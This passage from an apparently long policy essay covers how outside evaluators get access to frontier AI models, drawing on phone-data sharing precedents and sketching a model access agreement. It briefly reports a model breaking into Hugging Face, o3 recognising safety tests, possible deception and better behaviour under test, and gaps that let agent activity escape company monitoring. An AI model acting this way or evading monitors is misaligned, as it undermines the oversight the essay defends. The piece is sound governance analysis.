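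The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. He also said that talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that is confidential under company policy. A company can also enforce a confidentiality policy more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. The public evidence does not settle what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed or how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, so an outsider cannot judge the case.

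*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the risks of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral. But the argument does not depend entirely on the researchers' account, because even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, it investigated and decided a case about contact with its own evaluator.

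In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could affect the pilots, because many engineers worried about a monitor would probably say nothing. They don't know which account of the dismissals is correct, but they do know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them connects the dismissals with METR. If engineers are not on Apollo's approved list, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before it can discuss the problem properly with them.

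Clear rules may also make some conversations easier, because employees on the list know that OpenAI has authorised them to talk, which they might have doubted after October. The people most likely to stay silent are those not on the list who have noticed something that neither OpenAI's management nor the assessors thought to ask about.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting any employee give Apollo a confidential lead without first telling the company. Apollo would still have to verify the lead or obtain an attestation before publishing it, which would keep rumours out of its reports. The change would make leaks of unrelated secrets somewhat more likely, but OpenAI already trusts the same six people with unreleased models and training records.

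## Which arrangements carry over to models, and which risks return

Letting researchers work on the company's own systems is the call-record arrangement that carries over best to models. Most of the others need changes, and handing over a copy cannot work for weights that a company must keep secret.

| Arrangement | Does it carry over to models? | Cases that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy under contract | No, for secret weights | Orange lent out samples of its records, but LLaMA's complete weights were public within a week |
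| Intermediary | With changes | Flowminder's maps served hundreds of relief operations, but Social Science One could not make Facebook deliver its data |
| Work on the company's own systems | Yes | METR works inside Anthropic much as Flowminder did at Ncell |
| Checked queries | With changes | NDIF runs outsiders' experiments on a shared model, but answers from OpenAI's interface gave away a model's last layer |
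| Ethics or project review | With changes | OPAL's councils looked for harm to groups, while Facebook could block projects that hurt its competitive position |
| Agreement before a crisis | Yes | Ncell signed before the earthquake, while investigators at OpenAI could not query the model that broke into Hugging Face |
| Publication clause | With changes | Vodafone Ghana can review what Flowminder publishes, and Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence |

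There is good evidence for letting outside researchers work on the company's own systems. In its March test at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could exclude an AI agent's activity from the company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought this would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a fault that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. A reviewer who only read documents would probably have missed both problems.

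There is less evidence that early agreements help with models. The investigators at OpenAI lacked important access, but an earlier contract might not have given it to them.

### Studying a population or studying the host

Flowminder's maps of displaced people could hardly hurt Ncell, whereas evaluators judge the product of the company that gives them access. The company therefore has a reason to pick friendly evaluators, narrow their questions and cut material from their reports. An intermediary or a publication clause that works well for mapping displaced people may offer little protection against such interference.

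Models are not the cause of this problem, since it also arose with Facebook's records.

| | Outsiders study something other than the host | Outsiders study the host or its product |
|---|---|---|
| Records about people | Flowminder at Ncell | Social Science One at Facebook |
| Models | Researchers using NDIF | METR at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI |

Facebook's data came late and incomplete, while NDIF's users can start a new experiment whenever they like. The host's interests are a plausible explanation for the difference, though four cases are too few to prove it, especially since NDIF's models are already public. If so, a company might readily admit researchers who study how its model stores grammar but resist those who study whether the model deceives people.

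Reviewers of phone-data projects ask whether the results could harm a minority or help a hostile government. Reviewers of model research should ask a similar question, because a study might reveal how to remove a model's safety training. They also need to be independent of the company, which could otherwise reject a project because it expects an embarrassing answer. Independence mattered less for phone data because the host had nothing to fear from the results.

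### Who suffers from a leak

A leak of call records mainly harms customers, and the operator loses little more than some of its reputation. A leak of weights may harm the public too, but it also costs the company much of what it spent on training. An AI company therefore has more self-interest in protecting weights than an operator has in protecting records, and a more convincing excuse for refusing access.

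A mobile operator can reduce the potential harm from sharing data by releasing only a small sample, as Orange did. Records from one customer in a hundred are still useful to a researcher. Model weights can't be sampled this way because an interpretability researcher needs all of them. Giving researchers the full model therefore means sharing everything a thief would need.

Weights may contain personal information as well. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite work that partly reconstructed GPT-2's training data. Someone who steals a model might therefore extract text about people who never dealt with the company.

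### Large weights and small secrets

The size of the information being protected matters most for checked queries. A daily limit on outgoing data protects model weights, because they are large, but not short secrets or personal details, so an AI company has to read the results as well as measure their volume.

Whoever reads the results to check them for secrets also learns the findings before anyone else does. This was seldom a problem for operators, and at Ncell it would have been harmless, but at an AI company the reviewer could hold back an unwelcome result and call it a security precaution. The company can reduce this risk by giving the job to security staff who did not build the model, and by letting them object only on grounds that both sides have agreed in advance.

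Checks on outgoing files can't stop evaluators from leaving with what they remember. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who work in a company's offices learn how its engineers approach problems and may overhear conversations about other projects. A cooling-off period, during which evaluators may not join a competitor, would address this risk better. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

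### Risks that return

Delays in negotiating access do more damage when researchers study models than when they study records. Flowminder's agreement in Ghana took 13 months, but people were still migrating between the same districts when it was finished. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They also note that developers usually write a separate contract for each outsider and rarely publish it, so new evaluators can't easily build on the terms others have negotiated. Published templates would save time and help evaluators see when a company was offering one of them less than another.

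A company that can decide when to invite evaluators and when to stop may invite them mostly when it expects a good result. Companies that volunteer for scrutiny also take on legal and reputational risks that their competitors can avoid by refusing. This is a good argument for a legal duty to provide access, which would place the same burden on every company.

It has become more expensive for outside researchers to work independently of the host company. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI analysis alone cost roughly $400,000. Few non-profits could afford that often. If they accept free computing from the company they study, they have one more reason to stay on good terms with it.

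Selective publication can go further than cutting passages. Charnock and colleagues discuss, but do not recommend, an exit clause that would let a company block the findings altogether. If ten assessments took place and companies blocked the findings of the three that went badly, readers would see seven favourable reports and might conclude that assessments always go well. Requiring companies to disclose that each assessment had taken place would at least let readers notice that three reports were missing.

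Either side might use shared material more widely than agreed. Researchers used Orange's Senegalese records for work on Ebola after an exceptional authorisation, and an evaluator might likewise want to use material a company shared for one study to answer a different question. This is easier if the evaluator's account stays open after the work ends. A company might also train its models on an evaluator's test questions. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps some tasks private, puts marker text in its tests to help detect leaks, and gives companies only summary scores.

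Courts can also force a company to share a report more widely than it intended. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's analysis of a data breach. An AI company may therefore worry that an evaluator's private notes will end up in a lawsuit, even if the evaluator keeps every promise.

### Conversations and training data

The people whose words evaluators may read have the least say. A call detail record shows that two people talked, but a chatbot conversation contains what somebody wrote, perhaps about an illness, a debt or a colleague. The customer who wrote it accepted the company's terms, but the colleague did not, and neither did many people who appear in training data.

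The published pilot terms mostly avoid customers' conversations. Transluce can read many transcripts, but they come from OpenAI's earlier training and evaluation runs. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, gives the clearest general rule in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties, and accepts redactions that protect individual privacy.

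That rule covers what a company may withhold, but not the conditions under which evaluators may see personal data. The gap matters because some bad behaviour may appear only when real people use a model. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting a model grade many transcripts while people read a small sample.

Suppose evaluators want to know how often a chatbot deceives its users. A program on the company's server grades 1 million conversations and flags 2,000. The evaluators read 100 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and find deception in 30. That suggests about 600 cases among the 2,000, or 0.06% of all conversations.

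The program may also have missed some cases. If the evaluators read 100 of the other conversations and find no deception, they can be 95% confident only that the rate among them is below about 3%, which could still mean nearly 30,000 cases. To lower that limit to 0.06%, they would have to read about 5,000 conversations and find no deception. Getting better evidence therefore means intruding on more conversations, and someone other than the evaluators should decide when the evidence justifies the intrusion.

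Removing names would not make those conversations anonymous. A woman who mentions her village school and a rare illness may be as easy to recognise as a phone customer whose movements somebody knows. The conversations should stay on the company's machines, and the readers should promise not to identify anyone and take away only totals.

Evaluators studying training data will often need only totals from the start. To check whether a model saw certain test questions during training, they can run a search on the company's server and get back the number of matches. They may need to read some material in full, such as reinforcement learning tasks, but a random sample of it would usually contain less about private individuals than a sample of customers' conversations.

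Employees' privacy also needs protection. Internal messages may contain personal matters unrelated to safety, so evaluators should start with the channels of the teams they are studying.

European data protection law could complicate these arrangements. Flowminder can act as a mobile operator's data processor, but an evaluator who decides what to investigate, and how, doesn't fit that role well and would probably become a controller. The parties need to settle the evaluator's role before anyone reads users' conversations.

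Companies can also use privacy as an excuse to refuse access. An AI company that refuses on privacy grounds should therefore have to propose a safer way to answer the researcher's question, as platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### The standards now on offer

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September 2026. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest.
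- Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can talk to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators' funding survives an unwelcome finding.
- Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Some of the letter's signatories work for organisations, including Transluce and METR, that want this access, so the letter is partly a negotiating position. Its conditions are still a reasonable response to the problems at Facebook, Anthropic and OpenAI.

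The forum's AEF-1 standard is more practical. SecureBio, which helped write it, groups its requirements under sufficient access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods and protection of sensitive information. Under SecureBio's own version, a developer can ask for the removal of confidential business information, but not of a result because it is unfavourable.

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published the framework by Hurel and colleagues with Google's support. It draws on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access adds to different security risks. Here are its ratings for the three kinds of access that matter most to an interpretability team.

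| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding the model from what an outsider learns | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Getting round safety training | High | Medium | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
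| Stolen passwords or keys | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the agreement | Medium | – | High |

The matrix's ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and some are doubtful. An account that can still read a model's internals after the work has ended is surely a risk, but the matrix leaves that cell blank. It also treats a permanent change to the weights and a brief change to activations as the same kind of access, although the activation change disappears when the run ends.

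Hurel and colleagues class the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure. Meta didn't intend the leak, but someone seems to have posted the files on purpose, and the security training that Hurel and colleagues recommend for preventing accidents would not have stopped that person. None of the eight risks in their matrix is specifically about the people whose words are in the data, or about test questions leaking to the company. The matrix is useful for choosing security measures but covers only part of what an agreement needs.

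In their paper published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Charnock and colleagues fill much of the gap with seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish and who is told about serious problems. Besides continuous access and quarterly reports, the researchers want each company to publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and why it declines any others.

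Two public rules give evaluators some leverage. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models and to giving them "sufficient access, information, time and resources". That promise is vague, but the other documents can help make it specific. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. They must also publish a framework describing how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The audit is much narrower than an open investigation, but companies can't choose to skip it.

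### An agreement for a team of four

Suppose four university researchers want to know whether a company's unreleased model recognises safety tests and behaves better because of it. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the team wants to find a pattern in the model's activations that signals a test, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse.

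The researchers and the company are invented, as are the numbers in the clauses. The first four clauses cover the work itself.

1. Scope. The team studies whether the model recognises tests and how this affects its behaviour. It may follow up any other sign of danger it comes across, after telling the company.
2. Access. The team may send prompts to the model and read and change its activations. It chooses six checkpoints from a complete list. It gets the documents that the company's own researchers would have for the same task.
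3. Further requests. The company answers within three working days. If it refuses, it gives a specific reason and offers a safer alternative where one exists. The team may publish its requests and the company's answers.
4. Time. The team works for 60 days, starting at least 40 working days before the model's release. For a year afterwards, it may return within three working days of a serious incident involving the model.

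Letting the team choose the checkpoints prevents the company from picking only the ones where the model behaved best. The right to publish refusals comes from Transluce's terms, and would probably help the team more than a long list of promised documents, since nobody can foresee everything it will need. The right to return applies the lesson from Nepal, where the parties had signed their agreement before the earthquake.

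The next four clauses protect the model, the people in the data and the team's tests.

5. Security. The team works in the company's offices, on the company's computers and on a separate copy of the model. Each account belongs to one person and expires on the last day. The company may log what the team does but may use the logs only for security.
6. Results. Weights and raw activations stay on the server. The team may take out 10 megabytes a day, within a single limit for all outsiders. A security officer who did not work on the model has two working days to check results for listed trade secrets, personal data and dangerous instructions.
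7. Personal data. The team writes its own test prompts. It may run approved programs on customers' conversations and receive totals. To read any conversations, it needs permission from a privacy board that is independent of both sides, and it may read at most 100. Nobody may try to identify anyone.
8. The team's tests. The company may not train on the team's prompts or give them to anyone else.

RUSI rates the risk of tampering as high when researchers can change a model's internals. Here, the team works on a separate copy, which largely removes that risk because nothing the team does can affect the model that customers will use. Reading internals still carries a high risk of theft, so clause 6 keeps raw activations on the server.

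The team has to compare tests with real use, so Clause 7 can't simply ban the use of customers' conversations. If the supposed test pattern is just as strong in ordinary conversations, it probably reflects something else. A program can measure the pattern's average strength across 10,000 ordinary conversations and return a single number, so the team may never need to read any of them. The privacy board draws on OPAL's ethics councils but must be able to meet at short notice, because the team has only 60 days.

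The last six clauses deal with independence and publication.

9. Staff. Any employee may speak to the team in confidence about the model's safety. The team must confirm what it hears from another source before publishing it.
10. Money and ties. The company pays for computing and nothing else. The university guarantees the team's salaries for the whole project. Team members disclose their ties to AI companies, and for a year afterwards they do not work for this company or its competitors.
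11. Publication. The company sees the report 20 working days before publication. It may correct errors and ask for redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. A neutral expert chosen by both sides settles disputes within ten working days. The team marks each redaction and states whether it affects the conclusions.
12. Urgent findings. The team reports a serious danger to a named senior employee within a day. If the response is inadequate, it goes to the board's safety committee and, as a last resort, to a government body.
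13. Legal protection. The company will not sue the team for work done in good faith under the agreement. If a court demands the team's notes, the team tells the company unless the law forbids it. Both sides keep their legal right to report wrongdoing.
14. Ending. Either side may end the agreement for a serious breach, but not because of a finding. The neutral expert keeps a sealed copy of the team's notes for two years, and the team deletes its own. If the work ends early, the team may publish the reason and what it has found, subject to clause 11.

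Clause 9 is looser than OpenAI's terms, under which the company learns of conversations with employees who are not on its list. OpenAI already has rules on cooling-off periods and conflicts of interest, so clause 10 should be easier to agree on. But a year is a sacrifice for a young researcher, so some good candidates would decline to join the team.

The grounds for redaction in clause 11 come from the AI Evaluator Forum. The clause's last sentence goes a little further than METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where METR tried to show wherever unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions. Clause 11 also covers results about unreleased models, which OpenAI did not allow Transluce to publish. A company will probably resist including these results. It will probably also resist the neutral expert, because one more person would learn its secrets. The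 university could give up the expert if it had to, but it should keep the right to mark redactions, because readers could otherwise mistake a redacted report for a complete one.

The company would probably also object to the government body in clause 12. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule may discourage companies from taking part while assessments are voluntary. Limiting the rule to imminent danger and likely crimes might help.

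If the company broke the agreement, the university could sue, but a court case would take longer than the project and few universities would want one. The team would rely mostly on its right to tell the public, as Social Science One did with little immediate effect. The agreement also can't prove that the company has given the team the right model or a complete list of checkpoints. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues thought was not yet feasible.
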